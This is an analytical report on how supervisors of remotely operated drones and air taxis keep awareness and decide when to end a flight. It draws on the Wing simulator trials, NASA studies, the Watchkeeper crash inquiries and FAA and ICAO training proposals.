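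Wisk's supervisor could talk to other people, but each would see only part of the problem. A controller can refuse a diversion because of traffic but does not know how much battery energy is left, and a vertiport manager knows about the pad. The fleet manager comes closest to being a second dispatcher, though mainly before takeoff. A colleague can help a supervisor who has become attached to a bad plan in flight only if the colleague knows the situation well enough to object and has the authority to be heard.

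Dispatch gives some reason to think that people can develop judgement about flights without flying. Researchers could test this better by giving the same diversion problems to dispatchers who had been pilots and dispatchers who had not, then comparing their choices. Even if the two groups did equally well, their judgement might depend on making such decisions daily and having a captain to question them.

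A supervision centre could reproduce some of those conditions. Before seeing the software's figure, the supervisor could estimate how much energy an aircraft will have left on arrival, then compare the estimate with the actual amount after landing. This would supply the feedback that Volz's students lacked. To practise diverting, the supervisor could pick one routine flight each shift, decide where it would go if its pad closed, and defend the choice to a colleague who argues for somewhere else. Volz's experiment did not test such exercises, but they would take only a few minutes and would not affect the real flight.

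## Delivery drone pilots: awareness of the surrounding airspace

At the drone-delivery company Wing, one pilot on the ground oversees many drones and cannot steer any of them. If the pilot misreads the surrounding traffic, nobody is on board to correct the mistake, whereas an airliner's captain can correct a dispatcher's. This is one of the existing jobs closest to supervising an air taxi. Researchers have tested how well Wing's pilots keep track of the surrounding airspace for an hour, but apparently not whether that skill fades over months.

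### Awareness without a window

Endsley's definition of situation awareness, which Chancey and Politowicz use in *NASA Study* (2024), has three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means for the task, and projecting what will happen next. An airline pilot does this for one aircraft and gets much of the information without effort, through the window, the radio and the aircraft's movement. A supervisor has only the screens and the radio, and has to choose which aircraft to look at.

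Suppose a screen shows 30 crewed aircraft and one of them, a helicopter, starts to descend. The supervisor first has to notice that this matters, although the helicopter's symbol looks like all the others and only the altitude beside it is changing. The supervisor then has to work out how high the air taxi nearest the helicopter is, where it turns next and how long it could wait, perhaps after ten minutes without looking at it. The supervisor also has to predict how any change would affect the other aircraft. For example, if the air taxi holds for four minutes, it may reach its landing pad at the same time as the one behind it.

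### An hour with up to 96 drones

Adams, Sanchez and colleagues at Oregon State University tested Wing's pilots on the company's simulator (*OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, 2024). Seven pilots took part, but the researchers excluded one pilot's results because the simulator was set up wrongly. The other six had been in their jobs for one month to four and a half years. All held the FAA certificate for flying small drones, and three also had a pilot's licence.

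Software assigned each order to a drone, which flew the delivery, returned and landed by itself. The pilots could give only two commands. They could pause departures, in which case the drones already in the air finished their deliveries, or they could command an immediate landing. Wing's pilots very rarely command an immediate landing, and the researchers left it out of the trials to reduce variability. They therefore tested only the pilots' decision about whether to keep sending out drones.

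Each pilot sat at two monitors. One showed the drones and a line of weather data, and the other showed a map of crewed aircraft over an area of 37 by 20 miles around Dallas and Fort Worth. Every pilot completed two 60-minute trials on the same day. The first trial had about 30 drones in the air, launched from either 10 or 24 sites. The second had more than twice as many drones, always launched from 24 sites. Each trial began with a quiet period and alternated between three quiet periods and three eventful ones, all ten minutes long. One eventful period had one crewed aircraft to watch, another had two, and another had bad weather.

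| Launch sites | Average drones in the air | Pilots | Estimated workload (0 to 100) | Correct answers about the situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27 | 3 | 28.5 | 93% |
| 24 | 31 | 3 | 29.4 | 93% |
| 24 | 76 | 6 | 29.2 | 96% |

The researchers estimated workload from the pilots' heart rate, breathing, eye movements, voice and muscle activity. They counted scores of 20 to 59 as normal. The average scores were towards the low end of that range, and more than doubling the number of drones made no difference to them.

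Adams and colleagues had predicted that more drones would have little or no effect on the pilots, although a computer model they adapted for the study predicted a higher workload. The model gives the workload of monitoring *n* drones as *w* = *a*(1 + *r* ln *n*), where *a* is the workload of monitoring one drone and *r* sets how fast it grows. With their value of 0.5 for *r*, going from 30 drones to 76 adds about 17%. This increase did not occur, perhaps because extra drones add little work for pilots who are mainly watching for helicopters. Eye tracking showed that the pilots spent 71% of their display-viewing time on the map of crewed aircraft and only 24% on the drones.

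The report concludes that these results "debunk" the theory that pilots perform worse with more drones. That claim is too strong for a study of six people. Every pilot also did the trial with more drones second, so practice may have hidden a drop in performance. The conclusion may well be right for Wing's service, where a drone seldom needs individual attention. It is less likely to hold for air taxis, because passengers can fall ill and the supervisor has to choose a landing site for each aircraft.

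The pilots looked in the right places. In the trials with more drones, the first crewed aircraft appeared in a part of the map that the pilots normally ignored, and they looked there three times as often as in the first quiet period. They also looked up more details about the traffic. However, the researchers had designed these encounters so that no pause would be necessary, so a pilot who misunderstood all of them and did nothing would still have made the right decision.

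### The weather change that pilots missed

The researchers checked the pilots' awareness by asking them three questions in each ten-minute period: which crewed aircraft in the outer part of the map was behaving most erratically, whether they expected to change the system's status in the next three minutes, and whether the system's ability to operate would change in the next two minutes.

Most of these questions were easy. Outside the encounters, naming any crewed aircraft on the map counted as correct, and the right answer to the other two questions was nearly always no. A pilot who named an aircraft at random and always said no would have answered at least 14 of the 18 questions in a trial correctly, or 78%, which makes the pilots' scores of 93% and 96% less impressive.

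The questions asked during the bad weather were a better test. In the first trial, the wind increased from 12 to 22 knots about 52 minutes into the hour, and the researchers expected the pilots to pause deliveries for the rest of the trial. When asked about the system's status more than two minutes later, four of the six pilots answered incorrectly, and three were still wrong more than five minutes after the change. Adams and colleagues attributed the errors mainly to pilots not noticing the new weather.

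The display may partly explain why pilots missed the wind change. Wing's pilots normally use live weather tools, but the trial replaced them with coded text, so a rise in wind from 12 to 22 knots appeared as a change from "16012KT" to "17022KT". An alarm would probably have caught their attention. Of the time pilots spent looking at the displays, only 5% went to the weather display, which was reasonable while nothing changed but made them likely to miss the one change that mattered.

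In some ways the trial made it easier to notice problems than it would be at work. The researchers questioned the pilots five times in every ten minutes, and some of the questions were close to a prompt to check whether operations should stop. On a real shift nobody would prompt them, and their attention might drift, as the 747 pilots' attention did when the autopilot was flying. The Wing pilots' estimated workload also fell from one quiet period to the next.

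In the second trial, only two of the 12 corresponding answers about the weather were wrong. The pilots may have become better at checking the weather, or they may just have remembered that bad weather came near the end. Most had also been told roughly when to expect an update. A fairer test of learning would introduce a different change the second time, such as a temporary closure of part of the airspace.

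Adams and colleagues planned a second phase with conditions they expected to be harder for pilots, such as larger areas and more varied geography. Aptima's *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary* (2025) records that Adams was still presenting the first phase in July 2025, and the team does not appear to have published results from the second.

At that meeting, Adams argued that communication demands affect workload and performance more than the number of aircraft does. The Wing trials could not test this because the pilots did not talk to staff at the launch sites and had no messages to answer. Adams and Sanchez have also used a simulation to study one person supervising four aircraft at a wildfire. Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* describes a moment in the simulation when the supervisor cannot take in a radio instruction while changing one aircraft's path to avoid a collision.

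### Returning to an aircraft after an interruption

After two minutes on one aircraft, a supervisor has to catch up on what the others are doing. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argued that estimates of how many drones one person can control have to include the time drones spend waiting for that person. A drone may wait while the operator works out what it is doing and gives it instructions, while the operator deals with other drones, or because the operator has not noticed it needs help.

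A small loss of skill matters more when several aircraft need help at once, because the delays add up. Suppose three air taxis need new instructions at the same moment, and the supervisor takes 20 seconds to regain awareness of each one's situation and 40 seconds to choose and send a command. The last aircraft gets its command after three minutes, when it has flown about six nautical miles at Wisk's planned speed. If the supervisor is out of practice and needs 40 seconds to regain awareness of each situation, the last command goes out after four minutes and about eight nautical miles. (The supervisor's times are invented.)

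Chancey and Politowicz, of NASA's Langley Research Center, designed an experiment called DRACO to study this problem. They planned to recruit 30 people who had flown drones or held at least a private pilot's licence. Each participant would watch ten-minute recordings of two or four air taxis, one fewer or one more than the three that Wisk and NASA later simulated. Participants would give no commands, but they would need to know enough about each aircraft to be ready to act.

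A memory task interrupts the recordings. The participant sees a series of positions and says whether each one matches the position shown three steps earlier. This occupies the kind of memory a person would use to track aircraft on a map. The researchers vary how often the interruptions come and how long they last, and leave some recordings uninterrupted for comparison.

The researchers stop each recording three times to ask about details such as each aircraft's location, altitude and heading, and which sector of airspace it will enter next. Participants also rate their confidence in each answer. These ratings are useful because a supervisor who knows that their picture of the airspace is out of date can look again before giving an order, while one who is confidently wrong might divert an aircraft into traffic.

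Chancey and Politowicz predicted that people would forget details during long interruptions, but would forget less if they had a more accurate mental model of the operation. They measure these models by asking participants to rate how closely pairs of concepts are related. If they are right, knowing how the system works helps supervisors stay aware of the airspace. For example, a supervisor who knows the aircraft's usual descent profile can estimate how low it should be after an interruption.

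NASA does not appear to have published any results from DRACO, so it is not yet known whether they support these predictions. Eight people had taken part by October 2024, and the researchers planned to start submitting papers in March 2025.

The earlier experiments that Chancey and Politowicz review had mixed results. In a 2014 study by Gartenberg and colleagues, students who were interrupted while watching videos of vehicles understood the situation less well than other students, but were not significantly worse at reporting the basic facts. In a 2004 study by Cummings, experts who paid more attention to a chat window performed worse at their main task, but did not answer questions about the situation significantly less accurately.

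The 2014 result is more worrying for a supervisor. After a long call with a controller, the supervisor might read out every aircraft's altitude correctly and still not realise that two aircraft will need the same landing pad. An examiner who asked only where each aircraft was would not discover that the supervisor had missed the conflict.

A supervisor can avoid some interruptions by handing a troubled aircraft to a colleague. According to Aptima's summary, Langley plans to do this in its own flights with several drones, so that one person can concentrate on the aircraft with a problem. But the colleague has to work out the state of an unfamiliar aircraft just when something is going wrong with it, so the handover needs practice.

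### From four aircraft to ten

Langley has also worked with the Florida Institute of Technology on a display for supervising several aircraft. Sun, Carmody and colleagues described it in a January 2026 aerospace conference paper, published in AIAA's *Human-Machine Teaming*. The team asked Langley's drone operators what they needed, then built and evaluated prototypes, according to *Research Areas*, a web page of the institute's ATLAS Lab.

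According to Aerospace America, the paper concluded that going from four aircraft to ten "would fundamentally change the task" and would probably require a new display. This conclusion rests largely on what operators said about static mock-ups. When they saw a picture of the screen with ten aircraft, they were concerned about the amount of information and thought that monitoring so many would leave them much less attention for the rest of the display. The researchers flew five real drones at once, but each supervisor watched only one. They also ran simulations with several aircraft per supervisor and asked the operators for feedback.

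Operators' comments are good for finding out that a screen is too crowded, but less good for predicting performance. People might adapt to ten aircraft after a week of practice, or they might do worse with four than they expect. The mock-ups cannot establish a practical limit, although Virginia Stouffer, a consultant who attended the presentation, took it as a first indication of one and said that more than four aircraft would be problematic. Michael Politowicz, who worked on both the display and DRACO, told the magazine that how many aircraft operators can handle depends mainly on what they have to do.

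This helps explain how Wing's pilots could oversee 76 drones while Langley's operators worried about overseeing ten. A Wing pilot in the trials made one decision for the whole fleet. If the wind was too strong for one drone, it was too strong for all, and the pilot did not need to know where each one was. Langley's operators expected to follow each aircraft individually.

Predicting how aircraft will affect one another also gets harder quickly as their number grows. Four aircraft form six pairs that could conflict, while ten form 45. Software can check all 45 for possible collisions, but a supervisor who sends one air taxi to an alternate site still has to think about which of the other nine might need the same space. Displays designed for one aircraft may not help much with this. Rorie, Monk and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-UAS HITL*, noted that NASA's early work on displays for avoiding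 traffic assumed each pilot controlled at most one aircraft, and that controlling several would probably need new requirements.

*A Remote, Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Multiple-Drone Delivery Operation* (Sadler, Chandarana and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment at NASA's Ames Research Center in which people rerouted several delivery drones at once when part of the airspace suddenly closed. Participants nearly always kept the drones out of the closed area, with or without automated help. With help, they responded faster, chose more efficient routes and found the work less demanding.

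Participants had more difficulty when terrain was in the way. They often had to send a drone more than one new route, which they seldom needed to do when they could steer around the closure. This may be because a three-dimensional path is hard to predict on a flat map. The response times are only a rough guide, because the pandemic kept participants out of the laboratory and they had to tell a researcher what to enter. The experiment did not test whether people who always had automated help would later be worse at rerouting without it, as Volz's students were at calculating without software.

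### Losing the picture and losing the skill

A supervisor who loses track of the surrounding airspace during a phone call can recover by looking carefully at the screen, but that is not enough if their skill at building awareness of the airspace has faded over months.

The Wing trials measured pilots' awareness of the surrounding airspace during a single hour, and DRACO was designed to measure it over ten minutes. The Langley display study collected operators' views on whether they could maintain that awareness. None of them measured a loss of skill over months. ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements for Multi-UAS Components*, a review funded by the FAA, found little research on controlling several drones through all phases of flight, and listed the effects of education and training among the gaps.

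Some of these skills may not decay seriously. Adams and colleagues chose crewed aircraft and bad weather for their trials because Wing's pilots deal with them on normal shifts and so regularly practice noticing them. An air taxi supervisor would also watch traffic and weather every day, but would get less practice at rebuilding a detailed picture of one aircraft in trouble and predicting how a diversion would affect the others. At Wing, lack of practice is most likely to affect the order to land immediately, which the trials left out.

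Separating the two kinds of loss would require testing the same supervisors at different points in a shift and again months later. The invented figures below show how often a group of supervisors correctly predicts where each aircraft will be in three minutes.

| | 5 minutes into the shift | 55 minutes into the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Just after training | 90% | 75% |
| Six months later | 70% | 55% |

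In both tests, the supervisors get 15 percentage points worse during the shift, which suggests that they lose track of the surrounding airspace as time passes. They are also 20 points worse after six months, even at the start of a shift when they are fresh, which suggests a loss of skill. A one-hour trial like Wing's could fill only one row of this table.

The researchers would need to keep the display the same and use new traffic of equal difficulty, so that supervisors could not answer from memory of the earlier test. They would also need to give each supervisor a proper handover first, or they might mistake missing information for a lack of skill. It would help to record how long each answer takes, because a supervisor who gets everything right but needs twice as long might pass a written test and still be too slow with three aircraft waiting.

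Wing would be a good place to study how pilots develop this skill. Half the pilots in the trials had no licence to fly a crewed aircraft, and at least one had been in the job for only a month. Adams and colleagues did not compare the licensed pilots with the others, and three pilots in each group would have been too few to show much. If Wing tested its recruits every month from their first day, it could find out whether people who have never flown learn this skill as well as those who have, and how long it takes them.

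## Watchkeeper drone losses: deciding when to end a flight

Adams and colleagues did not include the order to land immediately in their trials at Wing, so the trials provide little evidence about how people make irreversible decisions. Two accidents involving the British Army's Watchkeeper drone provide more. In March 2017, over Cardigan Bay, a crew responded sensibly to a series of alarms but did not know that the aircraft's backup computer could not fly it. In June 2018, a pilot cut the engine of another Watchkeeper as it climbed away automatically from a failed landing.

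Watchkeeper was a surveillance aircraft with a wingspan of nearly 11 metres and a maximum weight of 500 kg. Thales led the group of companies that built it. In November 2024 the British government announced that it would scrap the whole fleet, according to Drone Wars' *Watchkeeper drones scrapped*.

### Orders from a keyboard

The Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK043) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019), the military inquiry into the 2017 accident, explains that the crew controlled the aircraft only indirectly, by sending commands to an onboard computer that moved the control surfaces. They worked in a container on the ground with screens, keyboards and mice, and had no stick for flying the aircraft. The joysticks on their desk connected to the computer that ran the cameras, radar and data links.

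The crew could order the aircraft to take off, follow a route, fly to a chosen position and altitude, go to an emergency recovery point, or land. They could also cut the engine. A computer on the ground checked their commands against terrain and airspace, and checked whether the aircraft could still glide to a recovery site. If the link failed, the aircraft followed a route the crew had set beforehand.

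These are close to a supervisor's high-level commands, but Watchkeeper's crew had more help. On the flight that ended in Cardigan Bay, five people were watching one aircraft: a pilot, a payload operator, an instructor, a commander and someone keeping a log.

### Twenty minutes over Cardigan Bay

The pilot and payload operator of WK043 were students. They had qualified on an earlier version of Watchkeeper in October 2016, and this was their second flight since then.

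Before Watchkeeper WK043 took off on 24 March 2017, a technician radioed two fault codes to the crew. The flight computer had two halves. Side A flew the aircraft, and Side B was supposed to follow along, ready to take over. Each code meant that one of the two data links was not reaching Side B. With only one code, Side B would still have received its commands through the other link, but with both it stayed in standby, a mode meant for an aircraft on the ground. The payload operator acknowledged the codes, the instructor called them normal, and the aircraft took off at 10:36.

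From 10:47 the crew received 21 alerts in nine minutes, an average of one every 26 seconds. Most early alerts concerned the throttle and engine speed. The displayed engine speed jumped between zero and more than 11,000 revolutions per minute. The first cautions cleared within 20 seconds, before the crew could finish the checks on their flight cards, and often came back. The payload operator looked for damage with the aircraft's camera and saw none. At 10:53 the commander asked for a senior engineer to help interpret the alerts.

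Based on their screens, the crew reasonably thought the engine was in trouble. The inquiry panel later concluded that the displayed engine speeds were false, since no engine could change speed that fast, and found no connection between these readings and what happened next.

At 10:55 Side A failed, probably because of a faulty fuse or capacitor. Side B took over in standby but sent no commands to keep the aircraft level. Watchkeeper had a basic mode meant to keep the aircraft straight and level if both sides failed, but the monitor that triggered it checked only whether each side was running. Side B was running, so the basic mode never started. The crew saw the aircraft spiral down through its camera and lost contact at 10:56:43.

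The crew had at most two minutes left and no obvious way to rescue the aircraft. Side B would leave standby only on a takeoff command, which was part of the launch sequence. Cutting the engine would have achieved little, because the aircraft was already falling into the sea.

The crew's most useful order was an earlier one to send the aircraft towards an emergency recovery point at sea, away from houses and other traffic. As a result, nobody was hurt. Their diagnosis was wrong, but the order suited almost any serious fault. The flight cards advised landing as soon as possible, and doing so might have got the aircraft down before Side A failed, but it would also have brought an aircraft with a suspect engine back over land. Given what the crew knew, sending it out to sea was good judgement.

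### Fault codes that everyone had learned to ignore

Refusing to take off with both codes showing would have saved WK043, but nobody on the crew knew enough to make that decision.

The codes were familiar, with one or both appearing on 45 of 96 flights from West Wales Airport since the start of 2015. Side B had stayed in standby on 25 of the 80 flights for which the panel had full data. WK043 had flown with both codes 11 times in the previous six weeks.

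The many uneventful flights were poor evidence that the codes were harmless. Suppose Side A fails on one flight in 100 (an invented figure). The chance of 25 flights without a failure is then 0.99 to the power of 25, or about 78%. A crew could easily fly for years without a working backup and never find out. Supervisors could likewise come to believe that a warning is harmless because it usually has no consequences.

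Written guidance did not correct the impression. In 2014 the manufacturers advised that either code was acceptable, but did not address both appearing together. Under a 2013 maintenance procedure, technicians were to replace parts if the codes persisted, but the panel found no evidence that anyone at the airfield knew of or followed it. The technician believed that the crew had a list of acceptable codes, the crew believed that these codes were acceptable, and neither thought they were taking responsibility for the risk.

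Nobody had taught the crew this, so they had not lost the knowledge through skill decay. The instructor's explanation of the codes was wrong, and a refresher course with the same instructor would have repeated the mistake. Morning Star's *IT glitch caused fourth army drone crash near Welsh village, report finds* says that inadequate training contributed to the loss, which fits this account.

The students may also have been rusty, having flown only once in five months. To address skill decay, Thales required a supervised flight after 31 days without flying and a remedial training plan after 90. The students were exempt from these rules but had to be current on the older version and in the simulator. The panel noticed that commanders had to keep up their live flying but not their simulator practice, although a simulator is the only safe place to rehearse most emergencies. But even pilots who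 had flown recently would have accepted the two codes, because they had learned that the codes were normal.

### How the inquiry weighed the causes

The panel called a factor causal if it led directly to the accident and contributory if it made the accident more likely. "Other" factors played no part in this accident but could cause or contribute to a future one. The table gives the main findings. Its last column is an interpretation and does not come from the panel.

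| Finding | Panel's category | Type of gap |
|---|---|---|
| Control passed to Side B while it was in standby | Causal | Design |
| The system could not tell which mode each side was in | Contributory | Design |
| Published information about the two codes was lacking | Contributory | Missing information |
| Technicians did not follow the repair procedure or report the codes | Contributory | Maintenance |
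| The technician and crew did not make clear who was accepting the codes | Contributory | Communication, including the crew's |
| The number and wording of the alerts overloaded the crew | Other | Design |
| The flight cards were hard to use, and there was no aircrew manual | Other | Missing information |

The crew played a small part in the loss. The panel's main criticism involving them is about a vague radio exchange, in which the payload operator could have asked whether the aircraft was fit to fly. A supervisor who accepts an aircraft from a technician needs the confidence to ask that question even when everyone else treats a warning as routine.

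The overload did not cause this loss, but it would matter to anyone deciding whether to end a flight. The flight cards ran to 263 double-sided pages, 143 of them about alerts. The two students' copies had different handwritten amendments. Many entries gave information but no action for the crew to take, and the panel thought these alerts distracted crews from assessing the aircraft's condition. A manual explaining how the aircraft worked would have helped crews diagnose faults, and an earlier Watchkeeper inquiry had already recommended one.

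The people responsible for the design also lacked systems knowledge, which limits what training can teach supervisors. The panel saw limited evidence in the safety case that anyone had understood how the components interacted. Richard Felton, a former head of the Defence Safety Authority, criticised both Thales and the Ministry of Defence for "not fully understanding how the Watchkeeper works", according to Janes, a defence publication.

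### Cutting the engine at 40 feet

The second accident is closer to a supervisor's decision to end a flight. On 13 June 2018, WK050 was landing at the same airport. The official report, quoted in BBC News' *MoD drone crashed into tree near Aberporth, report reveals*, confirms that the crew cut the engine after an automatic climb had begun.

WK050 touched down beyond its planned point and veered to the right. Its computer did not detect the landing, so it abandoned the attempt near the end of the runway and increased power. The aircraft took off again, and the pilot cut the engine when it was 40 feet up. It glided over a road and hit a tree about 900 metres beyond the landing point. Cambrian News' *Fire crews called after drone crash near West Wales Airport* reports a fuel spill but no injuries. A school holding a sports day was less than a mile away.

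According to the official report, the aircraft would have completed its go-around (a climb away from the runway for another attempt) if the crew had done nothing. They could then have ordered another approach.

BBC News gives the order of events but no times, so we can only estimate how long the pilot had to decide. An aircraft reaches 40 feet in about five seconds at an assumed climb rate of 500 feet a minute, or about two and a half seconds at 1,000 feet a minute. The pilot might have had a few more seconds while the engine gained power on the runway. In that time, the pilot had to see that the landing had gone wrong, work out what the aircraft was doing and choose between two opposite responses.

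To choose well, the pilot needed to know that the computer could fail to detect a touchdown, that it would then abandon the landing automatically, and that a climb near the end of the runway was therefore normal for a working aircraft. The pilot also needed to know where the aircraft would come down without power. Even someone who had learned all this in a classroom might not have recalled it within five seconds.

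Cutting the engine would have made more sense moments earlier, while WK050 was still rolling. Watchkeeper had no wheel brakes and relied on a hook that caught a cable across the runway. If WK050 landed beyond the cable, nothing would have stopped it quickly, and cutting the engine might have limited the damage. The pilot may have decided to do this while the aircraft was on the ground but pressed the control a few seconds too late. This is only a guess, but it shows how a sensible order can become disastrous in the time a person takes to carry it out.

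The official report named the engine cut as the cause of the accident. This places more responsibility on the crew than the WK043 inquiry did, although the pilot would not have had to decide whether to cut the engine if the computer had registered the touchdown. The Ministry of Defence (2019) released the report after a freedom of information request but withheld some technical details because it judged that releasing them would harm the contractor's commercial interests.

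The findings BBC News quotes do not establish whether the pilot had forgotten the automatic go-around, had never learned about it, or knew about it but did not realise it had begun. The error therefore cannot count as evidence of skill decay. A clear on-screen message that a go-around was under way would have helped in the third case and possibly in all three.

An earlier Watchkeeper crew also intervened in an automatic landing. In 2014 they engaged an override so that WK031 would land before a storm arrived, and the aircraft crashed, according to The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016). Even with a good reason to land, a person who overrides an automatic system needs to know what protection the system was providing.

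### Being wrong in either direction

Suppose a supervisor sees an aircraft do something unexpected near the ground and can either end the flight or wait. There are four possible outcomes.

| | The aircraft is under control | The aircraft is out of control |
|---|---|---|
| End the flight now | A sound aircraft is lost and may hit someone | The aircraft crashes, but closer and perhaps in a safer place |
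| Wait | The flight continues | The aircraft may crash somewhere worse |

WK050 belongs in the top left. Fear of the bottom right is what makes ending the flight tempting.

The supervisor could choose by comparing the expected loss from ending the flight with the expected loss from waiting. Let *q* be the probability that the aircraft is out of control, *C* the loss from ending the flight now, and *L* the loss from waiting if the aircraft is out of control. Waiting causes no loss if the aircraft is under control, so its expected loss is *qL*. Ending the flight is better when *C* is less than *qL*, which means *q* is greater than *C*/*L*.

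For example, suppose that ending the flight now would destroy a £6 million aircraft in an empty field. If the aircraft would otherwise crash in a similar field, *L* is also about £6 million, and the supervisor gains nothing by acting even if it is certainly out of control. If it might instead reach a school, the supervisor might treat the harm as equivalent to £600 million. It would then be right to end the flight if there were more than a 1% chance that the aircraft was out of control. (These costs, apart from the price of the aircraft, are invented.)

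Systems knowledge mainly determines *q*. A person who has never heard of an automatic go-around might see an aircraft climb unexpectedly and think it is probably out of control. Someone who knows the landing logic might put the chance at one in 1,000. If there were a school nearby and the threshold for cutting the engine were 1%, the first person would cut it and the second would wait, even though both cared equally about the children.

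The supervisor needs judgement to weigh the possible consequences, such as a certain loss now against a small chance of something much worse. Estimating those consequences also takes airspace awareness. The supervisor cannot determine from systems knowledge alone how much risk to people on the ground is acceptable.

An operating company could decide some of this before the flight, as Blanks and colleagues suggest for other contingency actions, by marking the areas where ending a flight is acceptable and setting a threshold for each. The supervisor would still have to estimate *q* from what the screen shows, and the WK050 pilot probably got that estimate wrong.

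If the aircraft carries passengers, ending the flight might kill them, so *C* could be as large as *L* or larger. The supervisor would almost never be right to end the flight unless the aircraft had a parachute and the passengers were likely to survive the descent. This may be why Wisk's job description leaves out termination. Ending the flight is a more realistic option for cargo aircraft.

### What a few more seconds are worth

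Termination is irreversible, so waiting has some value even when the supervisor is unsure, because they can still end the flight a moment later. This holds as long as the aircraft is not about to reach a more dangerous place. Five more seconds might have shown the WK050 pilot that the aircraft was climbing normally, but the pilot had to weigh that possibility against the aircraft moving further from the airfield each second.

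Waiting can also make termination safer. *Experimental Drone Variant 4J (UAS, registration N/A)* describes how a crew lost command and control of an experimental drone on Salisbury Plain in December 2025, and a navigation fault took it outside its permitted area. They ended the flight only after confirming that the drone was over a safe place. In the calculation, this means they waited for *C* to fall. The WK043 crew similarly sent their aircraft out to sea before they knew what was wrong. A supervisor worried about an aircraft could do the same while there is still time to think.

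Some failures leave no time to wait. The Royal Navy's *Naval aviator recognised for cat-like reactions to save £2.5m drone helicopter* (2026) describes a drone that was hovering 60 feet above the Gulf of Oman when a computer error sent it towards the water. Its operators were already in position to land it by hand and saved it one or two feet above the sea. An object in free fall covers 60 feet in about two seconds. A supervisor with no manual controls could not have saved it that way, and choosing a command from a menu would probably have taken too long. For failures this fast, the aircraft has to recover or end the flight automatically.

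A quick termination command is also easier to give by mistake. In 2020 a police drone fell about 70 feet into a pond in Sussex after its pilot accidentally operated the emergency cut-out, according to *Aeryon SkyRanger R60 (UAS, registration n/a)*. A confirmation step might prevent that, but it would take up some of the few seconds available in an emergency like WK050's.

### Practising the decision not to act

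*A human factors accident analysis framework for UAV loss of control* found that more experienced drone operators were more likely to attempt a recovery, and it proposes a method partly meant to make such attempts more likely. That aim is sensible when an aircraft really is out of control. But at Aberporth the best response was to leave the aircraft alone, so counting attempted recoveries would be a poor way to measure a supervisor's competency.

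Training could create the same bias. If every strange landing in a simulator turns out to be an emergency, trainees will learn to cut the engine whenever a landing looks strange. An instructor could instead mix automatic go-arounds with real failures that look similar in the first few seconds, then ask the trainee what the aircraft was doing and what would have happened without intervention. The answers would help the instructor distinguish a trainee who does not understand the landing logic from one who understands it but weighs the risks badly.

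Felton also criticised Thales and the Ministry of Defence for not making full use of simulation. A simulator would prepare supervisors to decide when to end a flight only if its go-arounds, alerts and delays matched the real aircraft's closely enough for trainees to learn the right signs.

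## What US proposals, ICAO and NASA training expect supervisors to know

No written material corrected the Watchkeeper instructor's mistake about the two fault codes. A written list of what a supervisor must know would let trainers check their teaching. The FAA has proposed rules for people who oversee drones flown out of sight. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN aviation agency, has published competencies for remote pilots. NASA's Langley Research Center has written a course for operators who take charge of a drone with no safety pilot nearby.

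### The FAA's Part 108 proposal

The FAA's proposal, Part 108, would cover drones that fly beyond the operator's visual line of sight (BVLOS) on jobs such as parcel delivery, farming and surveying. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, they would fly no higher than 400 feet and could weigh up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg) including their load, so a 500 kg Watchkeeper would have been light enough. The fact sheet does not include passenger flights, so the rule would not cover Wisk's air taxi, but the proposal shows what the FAA might expect of someone who oversees an aircraft without piloting it.

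The Part 108 rule was not yet final on 3 December 2026. It had been under federal review since 10 July, and the FAA had a legal deadline of 7 December to issue it (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The FAA's record (2025) shows more than a million public comments. When the agency reopened the comment period in January 2026, it asked about right of way and how aircraft broadcast their position, not about training.

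Part 108 would create two jobs. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the safety and security of the whole operation and for ensuring that staff are "properly trained and knowledgeable". Flight coordinators would oversee the aircraft directly and intervene if necessary. Their work, rather than the operations supervisor's, resembles that of Wisk's multi-vehicle supervisor. Commercial UAV News quotes the proposal as requiring every operator, large or small, to have an operations supervisor. Operators would appoint flight coordinators only "as needed", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*.

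Neither job would require a pilot certificate. In a passage quoted in DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025), the FAA reasons that the pilot's role shrinks as drones become more autonomous, and that the industry already relies more on technology than on human intervention to keep flights safe. DroneXL describes the remaining job as simply making sure that the automation does its job. This is harder than it sounds, and the pilot of the second Watchkeeper misjudged whether the automation was doing its job when the aircraft climbed away from the runway.

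The FAA's summary gives only a few clues to what these people would have to know. Operators would need to be familiar with the airspace and flight restrictions along each route, identify and reduce hazards, and have procedures for losing contact with a drone. The summary assigns these duties to the company without dividing them between the two jobs, and it sets no level of performance for a flight coordinator.

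Each company would decide what its training covers, according to *The Fine Print of Part 108*, a guide to the proposal by the trade publication Autonomy Global. The company's operations supervisor would be responsible for whether that training is adequate, according to a separate white paper (Autonomy Global, 2025). One company might therefore teach flight coordinators to work out which landing sites a drone can reach in a strong wind, while another teaches only how to pause departures, and both could describe their staff as properly trained.

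The FAA would have some chance to object. For riskier operations, operators would have to develop a training programme and obtain an operating certificate, which the FAA would grant only after a thorough review. Lower-risk operations would need only a permit, which the FAA could issue quickly.

### ICAO's nine competencies

ICAO's list is much more detailed. *Approval of Amendment 6 to the PANS-TRG* (2018) sets out nine competencies for remote pilots, each with a set of behaviours that an examiner can observe, 81 in all. The competencies took effect in November 2022 and are meant to help remotely piloted aircraft join international traffic. The last column below is an interpretation, not part of ICAO's list.

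| Competency | One of its behaviours | Survives without manual control? |
|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | Keeps track of time and energy | Yes |
| Application of procedures | Follows standard procedures unless safety calls for a deviation | Yes |
| Communication | Confirms that the other person has understood | Yes |
| Flight path management, automation | Monitors the automation and its changes of mode | Partly |
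| Leadership, teamwork and self-management | Intervenes confidently when safety requires it | Yes |
| Problem solving and decision-making | Finds out what has gone wrong and why | Yes |
| Workload management | Recovers from interruptions | Yes |
| Coordination and handover | Briefs the person taking over | Yes |
| Management of non-normal situations | Detects a possible loss of the data link | Yes |

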